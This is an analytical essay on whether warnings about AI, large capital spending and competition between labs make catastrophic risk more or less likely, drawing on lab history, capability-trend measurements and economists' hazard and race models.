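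If Anthropic's warnings were meant to keep regulators away, they failed. PRmoment's *Communications lessons from Mythos on power, control and risk* describes the Mythos launch as a message that gave the company an advantage but also exposed it to regulators, including the EU, which was reportedly in talks with Anthropic about the risk to banks and infrastructure. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, the US government ordered the company on June 12 to suspend its two most powerful models. Dozens of security executives objected in an open letter, arguing that the ability to find flaws is normal in any model that writes secure code. One of them, Chris Wysopal, told Fortune that taking the models away would hurt defenders as well as attackers. It isn't clear how far Anthropic's warnings prompted the order.

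### How alarm helped to create the leading labs

The best evidence that warnings can speed up AI comes from an earlier period, when a few founders and rich backers who feared the technology helped create three of today's leading labs.

Shane Legg founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. A year later, he told an interviewer that AI was his number one existential risk for the century. He and Hassabis had found an early investor, Peter Thiel, through the Singularity Summit, a conference run by the institute that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded to work on the dangers of superhuman AI. Jaan Tallinn, an engineer who helped build Skype, invested in DeepMind after Yudkowsky's writings convinced him of the danger. Musk also invested, and later said he wanted to keep an eye on the technology. Google bought the company in 2014.

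That purchase frightened the people who went on to found OpenAI. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good if someone other than Google developed it first. That December, they and several colleagues announced OpenAI as a nonprofit with $1 billion in pledges. Five years later Amodei and a group of OpenAI staff left, in part because they disagreed with the company about safety, and in 2021 they founded Anthropic. Tallinn led its first funding round, of $124 million, and Sam Bankman-Fried led a $580 million round in 2022. Bankman-Fried was then a cryptocurrency billionaire and a leading donor to effective altruism, a movement that treats extinction from AI as one of the world's most important problems.

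In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. He said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in it, helped DeepMind find funding when hardly anyone took the idea seriously, and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was teasing an opponent and had no inside view of DeepMind's early finances, but no one is better placed to describe the decision to start OpenAI.

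Somebody would very probably have built systems like today's without Yudkowsky's help. The most important technical advances did not come from people worried about AI's dangers. Researchers at the University of Toronto showed in 2012 that large neural networks could recognise images far better than older methods, and a team at Google published the design behind today's language models in 2017. Google also had a capable chatbot before ChatGPT appeared.

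It might have taken longer, however. Google was in no hurry to release its chatbot, and ChatGPT set off the public contest and the surge in investment. OpenAI bet earlier and more heavily than others on making models larger, and several people who argued for that bet later founded Anthropic. Even safety work sped it up. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind who were worried about controlling advanced systems published a way to train AI on people's judgments of its behaviour. OpenAI later used the method to turn an erratic text generator into a helpful assistant that it could release as a product.

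Nobody can say with confidence how many years sooner advanced AI will arrive because of the alarm, but a break-even point is easy to work out. Suppose the alarm raised the chance of advanced AI by some date from 40 to 50 percent. Total risk by that date would be unchanged if the alarm also lowered the risk from advanced AI, once built, by a fifth, for example because the people in charge of the labs take the danger seriously. If it lowered that risk by less, the worried founders raised the total risk. They also created two more competitors, each on the grounds that the existing leader could not be trusted, and competition may make cautious people less careful.

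### Buyers who believe the boasts

Boasts can also do harm by leading customers to trust a system with work it cannot do. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on describing AI in human terms, lists among the risks that users give a system unwarranted authority and that organisations overstate how independently it works.

IBM's Watson is a well-documented case. In 2011 the computer beat two champions of the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, and IBM began to promote it as a future adviser to doctors. University of Texas auditors found that the MD Anderson Cancer Center spent about $62 million on a Watson project and shelved it before using it to treat patients. IBM meanwhile sold a related product, Watson for Oncology, to hospitals in several countries. In 2018 the health news site STAT published excerpts from internal IBM documents describing "unsafe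 and incorrect" treatment recommendations by the product, which IBM had trained largely on a small number of invented patients. A doctor at one Florida hospital had complained to IBM that the hospital bought the product for marketing and in the hope that it would improve, but could not use it for most cases.

Nobody has shown that Watson injured a patient, and doctors could see that its advice was bad and ignore it. Hype about a weak product often corrects itself like this, because the product fails early and visibly. A more capable system is a greater worry if it performs well for months, earns its users' trust, and then fails in an untested situation. The most dangerous boast may therefore be about safety. A customer or government that wrongly believes a lab's safeguards work will give a powerful system more access than it should have, which directly raises the conditional risk.

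### Governments that believe them

In 1982 Japan's trade ministry began a ten-year project to build "fifth generation" computers that would reason and understand speech. The American computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned in a 1983 book that the United States was about to lose its lead. The Pentagon's research agency started its Strategic Computing Initiative that same year and spent about $1 billion on it over a decade, with plans for self-driving military vehicles and an automated assistant for pilots. Britain also set up a programme, but none of the three countries got the thinking machines it had hoped for.

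That race mostly wasted money, because the technology was nowhere near ready. If it had been ready, governments would have reacted in much the same way, and their haste could have been dangerous. Officials today hear much stronger claims, backed by better evidence. In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme to reach AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

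Warnings can push governments the same way. In September 2023 Oliver Dowden, then Britain's deputy prime minister, quoted the statement on extinction to the UN General Assembly as a reason to take the danger seriously. In the same speech he said that a global race had begun, in which companies and countries would push AI as far and as fast as they could.

### What else the alarm produced

Britain's response shows that alarm can have mixed effects. The government wanted Britain to become an AI superpower, and it also set up a taskforce to study the most dangerous models. The taskforce became the AI Security Institute, which three years later could check Anthropic's claims about Mythos. Without the warnings of 2023, the public would probably have had to take the company's word for those claims or dismiss them on instinct.

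In the United States, President Biden signed an executive order in October 2023 that required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about their safety tests. That gain ended in January 2025, when President Trump revoked the order. Alarm also built up the field of research on controlling advanced AI. Much of the field's early money came from donors such as Tallinn, who funded the labs as well.

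The effect on the public is less certain. Fortune reported in April 2026 that hostility to AI was rising, and partly blamed the labs, which had spent years telling people that their products might cause mass unemployment or extinction. But Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public pressure, because people find their own deaths hard to think about, exponential growth hard to imagine, and the messages remote from their own lives. Concern rises more when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. If that is right, campaigners who want stricter rules for advanced AI may do better to talk about these harms, which critics accuse them of ignoring.

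### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Shifting attention away from biased or faulty systems would be bad for the people those systems hurt. It would add to the risk of catastrophe only indirectly, for instance if governments failed to hire the inspectors and establish the legal powers they would later need for stronger systems.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings about extinction make people less concerned about AI's present harms. In three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, some participants saw five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, others saw headlines about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group saw none. The headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not consistently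 reduce concern about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. In every group, people were more concerned about these present harms than about extinction.

In the second experiment, however, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests, and it disappeared in the third and largest experiment. A larger limitation is that participants answered questions right after reading a few headlines. They did not have to divide a budget or draft a bill, so they could worry about both extinction and present harms without choosing between them.

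Legislators and donors do have to choose which AI risks to prioritise, and there is less evidence about how warnings of catastrophe affect their choices. Biden's order dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as catastrophic risks. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, a few months after extinction warnings drew wide attention, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, about four times as much per year. But three of the four discussions of risk at the British government's AI summit that November were about catastrophic dangers, and more than a hundred organisations had signed a letter complaining that the industry dominated the event. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, still holds that constant talk of doom has made AI's real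 harms worse. The experiments on individuals suggest otherwise. The review of human-like descriptions of AI concludes that the question is still open for institutions, and a few grants and one summit agenda are not enough evidence to settle it.

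## Does more investment bring dangerous systems sooner, and is sooner worse?

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier (Fitzgerald, *Follow the CAPEX*, 2026). They expect to spend $720 to $740 billion over the whole year, equal to more than 2 percent of American GDP. Much of it pays for data centres and their chips. There is good evidence that such spending brings more capable AI sooner. It is much harder to say whether sooner is worse, and in some economists' models, faster progress makes extinction less likely.

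### From money to capability

A data centre that draws one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. The four companies' combined budgets for this year would pay for about 19 of them. The companies keep some of their capacity and rent out the rest, partly to frontier labs. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic paid almost $10 billion for compute and infrastructure, up from $433 million in the whole of 2023. Its compute spending is growing about fourfold a year, and OpenAI's about threefold.

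AI labs spend less on staff than on compute. *Compute costs more than talent in AI* (2026) gives Epoch AI's estimates that Anthropic and two Chinese labs, Minimax and Z.ai, each put 57 to 70 percent of their 2025 spending into compute. For Anthropic, the estimate is $6.8 billion out of $9.7 billion. Spending on salaries is also a less reliable way to get more research done. In 2025, newspapers reported that Meta had offered a few researchers pay packages worth more than $100 million, but a researcher who moves from one lab to another doesn't increase the number of people in the field.

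One way more compute improves a model is by making it better at predicting the next word in a huge collection of text, which is the first stage of training. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI found that the prediction error falls smoothly but slowly as compute grows, by about 11 percent for each tenfold increase. Small reductions in error have come with large gains in what models can do, such as writing working programs. Since each further reduction of that size takes ten times the compute, labs have had to multiply their spending to keep up the pace. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute used to train leading models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010.

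Developers then have the model practise on problems whose answers a computer can check, and more compute allows more practice. The finished model also does better if it can work longer on a problem, or if many copies of it share the work. Labs also need compute to try out ideas, most of which fail. Epoch AI estimates that experiments took most of OpenAI's compute in 2024, far more than the final training of the models it released.

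The headline spending figures overstate the effect, however. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* concludes that most of the world's AI compute is probably used outside those labs. Extra money also cannot always buy more chips. Microsoft cut its forecast for the year by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) quotes the company's chief financial officer as saying, "We still have demand that exceeds supply." When supply is this tight, some of any extra spending only raises prices.

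A lack of capital could still limit how much AI labs build. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) notes that the largest labs plan projects costing tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, well beyond their profits, although it judged in August that finance was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. If the labs relied only on revenue from customers, they would have to build much less.

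### How fast the models are improving

METR measures AI progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) found that the time horizon on largely software tasks was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks.

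Estimates of how fast AI time horizons double are more reliable than estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reworked the calculation to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent, but a consistent error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than the next tenfold increase, from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Today's models are well past the 2-to-30-minute range, so this finding casts more doubt on the early part of the trend than on the recent part.

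A more serious objection is that METR's tasks are unlike real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's measure with data OpenAI and Google released on their own staff's use of AI. For the length of task that AI completes 80 percent of the time, the estimates were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend implied. If he is right, AI that can run a research project by itself is further away than the trend suggests, but in his data, AI still got better at real work within a few months.

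### How much would happen without the money

None of these measurements separates the effect of money from that of better methods. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and, within 18 months, 0.04 cents. Some of that fall comes from cheaper chips and competition between sellers. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found a slower fall, of 5- to 10-fold a year, and attributed about a threefold annual improvement to better algorithms.

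Suppose a lab's compute grows fourfold a year, and better methods make each chip three times as useful every year. The lab's effective compute then grows twelvefold a year. If the lab stopped buying chips but its methods kept improving at the same rate, the same twelvefold gain would take about two years and three months. A one-off doubling of its compute, on top of the usual growth, would put the lab only a little over three months ahead of schedule. Investment therefore matters most when it keeps growing year after year, and a one-off windfall changes very little about when the lab reaches a given level of effective compute.

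The example probably understates the importance of money, because researchers need chips to run the experiments that lead to better methods. Money matters more as AI takes over more of the research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data and interviews with staff. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own research probably accounted for most of the increase. Outsiders cannot fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. If the finding is correct, a lab can now add research capacity by buying chips, without having to hire researchers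 away from a rival.

### Why sooner might be worse

Some kinds of preparation take time, however much anyone spends. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it became law in August 2024. If the length of tasks AI can do doubled every 3.6 months over a period that long, it would double eleven times, and the law would have to govern systems able to do tasks about 2,000 times longer than the systems its drafters had in mind could do. Training inspectors and building up case law also take time.

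In safety research, too, one result depends on another. Researchers have to watch a model in use to learn how it fails, then devise a remedy, then find out whether it still works on the next model, so doubling the staff doesn't halve the time. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) suggests that if transformative AI could arrive soon, several years in which protective technologies advanced ahead of dangerous ones could be quite valuable.

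AI could also speed up safety research, which would then take fewer years, but it may not speed up all research equally. Epoch AI measured acceleration in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. There is not yet an automatic way to check whether a model has the goals its developers intended. If AI helps most with work that is easy to check, it will probably speed up capability research more than the hardest parts of safety research, leaving less time for those parts.

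### Would a delay leave a dangerous surplus of chips?

A common reply is that delay makes later progress more sudden. Suppose a treaty stopped labs from training larger models for two years, while chip makers carried on as before. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, a lab could train with nearly seven times as much compute when the treaty expired, and jump through stages it would otherwise have passed one by one. People who make this argument call the unused hardware an overhang, and they prefer steady progress, in which each new model differs only slightly from the last.

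Whether a surplus of chips would build up depends on why progress had stopped. A ban on larger models would remove one reason to buy chips, although companies would still want them to run existing models. A shortage of capital would slow chip factories as well as AI labs. Even a large jump after the treaty ended would take the lab no further than it would have got without the treaty, and there would have been two extra years of safety research. Delay would be worse only if the harm from the sudden jump outweighed the benefit of that research.

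The argument also does little to support more investment. In *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023), Sam Altman favoured building AGI soon partly because there would be less of an overhang. A year later, newspapers reported that he was seeking trillions of dollars for chip factories and data centres, which would increase the overhang. According to Epoch AI, the memory chips shipped through the end of 2027 could run between 33 and 171 million frontier-model agents at once. If someone discovered how to make such agents do research without supervision, that many could start almost immediately. Anyone who fears abrupt progress therefore has good reason to want fewer chips to exist at that point.

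### Does safety research need more capable models?

Another reply is that nobody can make a system safe before it exists. Researchers could not study whether a model's written reasoning reveals its plans until models reasoned in writing. Much of the earlier theory about imagined systems also proved hard to apply to language models.

The chance to study a new model is a good reason to want it, but a poor reason to hurry on to the next one. If a lab stopped training larger models, researchers could go on studying the existing ones for years. They learn most when they have a long time with each generation, and fast progress shortens that time. The argument that researchers need new models to study is stronger against people who would have stopped AI research in 2015 than against those who would slow it down now.

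### Danger per month and danger per step

People who favour speed are often thinking of state hazard, which builds up over time, while people who favour delay are often thinking of step hazard, which comes with each advance. In a simple example, the world must pass through three levels of capability, after which it has reliable defences and the danger is over. It can spend either four years or two at each level. The table gives the probability of a catastrophe before the danger ends, using invented hazards and the formula P = 1 − e^(−H).

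| Hazard | Four years per level | Two years per level |
|---|---|---|
| State hazard of 0.1% a month | 13.4% | 6.9% |
| Step hazard of 4% per level at either speed | 11.3% | 11.3% |
| Step hazard that grows with haste: 3% per level at the slow pace, 6% at the fast pace | 8.6% | 16.5% |
| The state hazard and the haste-dependent step hazard together | 20.9% | 22.3% |

In this example, moving twice as fast halves the cumulative state hazard, because the world is exposed to it for half as long. The extra speed doesn't change a fixed step hazard. If haste makes each step more dangerous, though, the extra speed nearly doubles the probability of catastrophe. When both kinds of danger are present, the two effects almost cancel out.

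The table covers all the levels, however long they take. In the first six years, the slow world completes only one level, so with the fixed step hazard it faces a 3.9 percent risk, while the fast world faces the full 11.3 percent. Delay therefore has some value for people alive now, even when the eventual risk is the same.

AI poses both state hazards, which persist while the world stays at one level of technology, and step hazards, which come from moving to a new level. Criminals can misuse a released model for as long as it is available, and wars or engineered pandemics could happen in any year while the world waits for better technology. State hazard can fall during that time, as it does when software companies repair the flaws that a new model can find. Training a model much more capable than any earlier one is a step. Loss of control looks mostly like a step hazard, since it depends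 on properties of a new system that nobody has yet observed. Someone who worries mainly about losing control of AI therefore has more reason to favour delay than someone who worries mainly about nuclear war and hopes that AI will help to prevent it.

### Models in which growth makes the world safer

The best-developed case for speed comes from the economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, start from the possibility that existing technology is already dangerous, so that standing still is not safe. Let A be the level of technology, δ(A) the hazard per year at that level, and v(A) the speed at which the world moves through it. The cumulative hazard is then:

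H = ∫ [δ(A) ÷ v(A)] dA

If v is higher, the world goes through the same levels but spends less time at each one. Doubling v everywhere halves H, as the first row of the table shows. The hazard per year may rise for a while because the world reaches the more dangerous levels earlier, but the chance that a catastrophe ever happens falls.

Their other reason for favouring speed is that richer people spend more on safety. A second car adds less to a family's happiness than the first did, but staying alive becomes worth more as the family gets richer. A richer society therefore gives up a larger share of its consumption for protection. Danger first rises with technology and then falls with wealth, as air pollution has in many industrial countries. Economists call this pattern a Kuznets curve, and faster growth means reaching its safe end sooner.

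In the original 2020 version, Aschenbrenner made the hazard depend on consumption, C, and on the output of safety goods, S:

hazard = constant × C^ε ÷ S^β

In the model from "Existential Risk and Growth", the exponent ε sets how strongly the danger grows with the size of the economy, and β sets how much safety goods reduce it. "Existential Risk and Growth" concludes that we might be living in a "time of perils", when technology can destroy us but we are not yet rich enough to spend much on preventing it. In that case, faster growth raises the danger at first but improves humanity's chances in the long run. But if ε is large and research yields less and less, it may be impossible to avoid an eventual catastrophe.

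The results change when advances themselves are dangerous. In a passage that *Strategy* (2026) quotes, the two economists accept that merely running risky experiments sooner does not change the cumulative danger from them, and that faster growth adds danger if the hazard rises more than in proportion to the rate of experiments. In that case, one speed minimizes the total risk. In the last row of the table, for instance, that speed is about three years and two months per level, which lowers the risk to 20.4 percent. If the state hazard were a tenth as large, it would be ten years per level. A revised version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), finds that the speed with the lowest risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high". It is above zero whenever there is any state hazard, but that alone does not show that today's speed is too low.

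The argument is about growth in general and fits investment in AI badly. The 2024 paper considers a "sector-neutral" acceleration, in which every technology speeds up, including the protective ones, but the money in 2026 is going mainly into making AI more capable and selling it. The favourable result also depends on the government responding sensibly to the danger, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner make an exception for extreme policy failures. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 online discussion of Aschenbrenner's work, one commenter objected that countries build dangerous technology because they fear being conquered, and will go on doing so however rich they become. The same may be true of labs that fear being overtaken.

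### How much danger is growth worth?

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, treats AI as a trade between growth and survival. In a simple version of his model, from *The AI Dilemma* (2024), AI raises growth to 10 percent a year but adds a 1 percent chance of extinction every year, and society decides how long to keep using it. Society should stop when:

value of a year of life ÷ a year's consumption = growth rate ÷ annual risk

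The right-hand side is 10. The left-hand side is about 6 today and rises as people get richer, at a rate that depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, society should run the AI for 40 years, become about 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If extra consumption loses its value somewhat faster, society should stop after four or five years, with about a 4 percent chance of extinction. *The Economics of p(doom)* also finds that tolerance of extinction risk depends heavily on this assumption. Jones found that people might accept fairly large risks if AI also made them live longer, because AI would then save lives as well as endanger them.

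Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumes that somebody will build the AI anyway and asks what share of GDP, s, should go on reducing the danger. At the best level of spending:

s ÷ (1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here δ is the risk of extinction, η is the percentage by which that risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent, and V is the value of a person's remaining life divided by a year's consumption. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, which makes V around 180. With a risk of 1 percent and a cautious η of 0.01, the right-hand side comes to 1.8 percent.

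His full calculation gives a much larger answer. He assumes that spending can remove at most half of the 1 percent risk, that one year's GDP would remove half of that part, and that the danger comes in ten years. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. When Jones ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, more than three times the four technology companies' capital budgets. It was zero in a third of the simulations, mostly those where the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. He gave no weight to future generations, and counting them would raise the figures.

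In the model, delay also lowers both annual safety spending and the risk that remains. If the danger is five years away, the best policy costs 16.9 percent of GDP a year and leaves a risk of 0.78 percent. If it is 20 years away, the best policy costs 10.2 percent a year and leaves a risk of 0.62 percent. Delay helps here because Jones assumes that safety depends on the total spent over the whole period. If researchers can learn little until the dangerous system is nearly ready, the extra years will help less.

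### The cost of waiting

If advanced AI could cure most diseases, delaying it would mean more deaths from disease, which these figures leave out. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. He considers only people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average, and supposes that a successful superintelligence would stop ageing and let them live for about 1,400. On those assumptions, launching it would lengthen the average person's expected life even if it had a 97 percent chance of killing everyone.

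That comparison is between launching now and never launching, so it does not show that launching now is better than launching a little later. Somewhat under 1 percent of the world's population dies each year. If success would save everyone still alive, a year's delay saves more lives on average than it loses whenever it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than about 1 percentage point. So even on Bostrom's assumptions, the world should wait while safety research is progressing quickly and launch once it slows.

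The case for waiting is much stronger if people who are not yet born count too. In his 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom calculated that lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years, because so many people could live in the future. Almost the only difference between the two papers is whose lives they count.

Under many of the assumptions Bostrom tries in his 2026 paper, the best plan is to move quickly until a superintelligent system is nearly ready and then pause briefly before fully deploying it. The pause would come when safety researchers could learn the most, because they would have the real system to study. But a lab that had just spent tens of billions of dollars to get there first would have to hold the system back while its rivals caught up.

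## Does competition for a large prize make AI companies less careful?

A lab that reaches advanced AI first may win most of the profit, while a catastrophe would hurt everyone. Economists call the extra value that goes to the leader the prize, and in most of their mathematical models of such races, a larger prize makes competitors less careful. The models' results differ on whether more money makes a race more dangerous and whether competitors slow down when the danger grows.

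### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

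Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Among companies, e is high when the winner takes nearly the whole market.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε ÷ μ. Winning is worth s × e more than losing, so the team gains ε × s × e ÷ μ. But it had a 1-in-n chance of winning anyway, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely by ε, which costs it ε ÷ n. Teams go on cutting safety until the gain no longer exceeds the cost, which happens at:

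s = μ ÷ (e × n)

If this is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. With two teams and both μ and e equal to 1, s is one half, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent and each team expects a payoff of 0.25. Each would expect 0.5 if both took full precautions, but a team that took them alone would lower its own expected payoff.

The table uses formulas from Armstrong and colleagues to show how the chance of disaster changes with the number of teams, their enmity and what they know.

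| Race | Nobody knows any capabilities | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams instead of two | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity halved to 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, μ doubled to 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

When μ is larger, talent and resources matter more and cutting corners helps a team less, so the risk falls. Adding teams usually raises the risk, except when μ is large and each team knows only its own strength. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

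Knowledge is dangerous in this model because the leader can use it to work out how much safety it has to give up. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety is its lead over the second team divided by e. With e at 1, a leader that is 0.4 ahead chooses a safety level of 40 percent. If investors then give the second team enough money to halve the gap, the leader drops to 20 percent. Investment in a challenger can therefore make the leader less careful, even if the challenger never wins.

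### When more money makes firms more careful

Money could also pay for precautions. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) offers the most direct theoretical test of whether resources change the risk, because its model lets each firm divide its resources between speed and safety. In the model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also lowers the conditional risk when the number of competing firms is below a critical level, but raises it when there are more firms than that.

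The critical number is the point at which achieving AGI stops being worthwhile for the firms on average. Beyond that point, they still race even though they expect racing to leave them worse off. Wioletta Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), her university's public policy school, that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

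A much simpler model of a race than theirs shows how the effect can change direction. Each firm puts a share of its resources into speed, and that share is also the chance of catastrophe if the firm wins. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 0 to the others, while a catastrophe is worth -1 to every firm. Firms discount the future at 5 percent a year. A poorly funded firm that put all its resources into speed would reach AGI in 20 years on average, and a firm with ten times the resources would take two years if it did the same.

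| Number of firms | Conditional risk, poor firms | Conditional risk, rich firms |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24% | 21% |
| 3 | 25% | 25% |
| 6 | 27% | 29% |

A firm that hurries gives up what it could have expected from letting the race continue. With two firms, AGI is good for them on balance. Extra resources bring it closer, so each firm has more to lose by taking risks and becomes more careful. With six firms, AGI is bad for them on balance because a catastrophe would harm all six, while only one can win. Extra resources then bring a bad outcome closer, so each firm has less to lose and less reason to be careful.

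In this simple race, the critical number of firms is 2 + 1/D, where D is a firm's loss from a catastrophe divided by the value of the prize. The table assumes that D is 1, which makes the critical number 3. If the loss is ten times the value of the prize, the critical number is 2.1. Extra money then does not help in a race with three firms, although these firms run a conditional risk of only about 5 percent.

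Total risk can rise even when conditional risk falls. In the two-firm race, the extra resources reduce the conditional risk from 24 to 21 percent, but they also raise the chance that somebody builds AGI within ten years from 21 to 88 percent. The ten-year total risk therefore rises from about 5 to 19 percent. Conditional risk is the more relevant figure only for someone who thinks AGI is coming in any case.

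Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts the whole industry towards speed and raises the conditional risk. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, though this would create other problems if it left power in few hands. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that rivals should slow down if one firm can convincingly commit to caution, and that a cautious public project could have the same effect.

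Their model could explain why some executives warn about AI and ask for regulation while spending billions on building it. A firm that expects the race to leave it worse off would welcome a rule that slowed everyone, but would gain nothing by stopping alone, so its request for regulation can be both sincere and self-interested.

### How much a month of delay has to be worth

Gan calculates the difference between what a racing lab would do and what all the labs would choose together. The model covers the dangerous period that ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab spends 5 percent of its compute on safety research and divides the rest between serving customers and research to make its AI more capable. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of every lab.

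Slower research usually lowers the cumulative hazard, H, by giving safety researchers more time. Gan calls the reduction in H from a one-month delay the "value of a month". A lab will accept the delay only if this value exceeds a minimum, which Gan calls the "hurdle".

If all N labs follow a common rule, they all wait and none loses its place. The only cost of waiting a month is that profits come a month later, which the labs discount at rate r. Gan sets r at 0.25 percent a month, so the labs should accept any month of delay that lowers H by more than 0.0025.

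A lab that slows down alone gets less out of it and pays more:

- Its own research causes only one Nth of the industry's hazard, so its delay lowers H by the value of a month divided by N.
- It still loses r, because its profits come later.
- It becomes less likely to win the prize. With N equal labs, each wins with probability 1/N, and a month's delay lowers this by κ × (1/N) × (1 − 1/N). Here κ measures how much the market rewards a head start.
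- The prize makes up a fraction, π, of the value of the whole industry, so it is worth N × π times what a single lab can expect to own. Multiplying this by the lost chance gives a cost of κ(N − 1)π ÷ N.

The lab accepts the delay if its share of the benefit exceeds the two costs. Multiplying everything by N gives the hurdle for the value of a month:

hurdle = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Gan uses three labs, a π of one half and a κ of 0.075, which means that a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 2.5. The first term is 0.75 percent and the second is 7.5 percent, so the hurdle is about 8.3 percent a month, 33 times the hurdle under a common rule. A racing lab would reject a month of delay that lowered H by 0.05, even though that is 20 times the reduction the labs would need to accept the delay together.

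| Scenario | Compute used for capability research | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two labs race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five labs race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs race for half the prize share | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| One lab follows the common rule alone | 35% at the other two | 20 months at the other two | 57% |
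| Common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 8% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The 6 percent figure depends on labs almost stopping capability research for years, which would be very hard to enforce. They still finish because their compute doubles every six months, so even a tiny share of it eventually becomes a large amount. A common rule that delays the labs by at most a year leaves a 47 percent risk, only slightly lower than in the race for half the prize share.

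A lab that restrains itself alone achieves only about a quarter of what the unlimited common rule would. Its rivals slow down, but only from 50 to 35 percent. This result agrees in direction with the finding that a credible commitment makes rivals more cautious, but it is less encouraging.

Competition for a large prize and labs' disregard for the harm to others each make the other more dangerous. In Gan's model, the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent when both are present. It falls to 12 percent if the competition is removed but labs still ignore the harm to others, and to 33 percent if the competition remains but each lab takes into account all the hazard from its own research.

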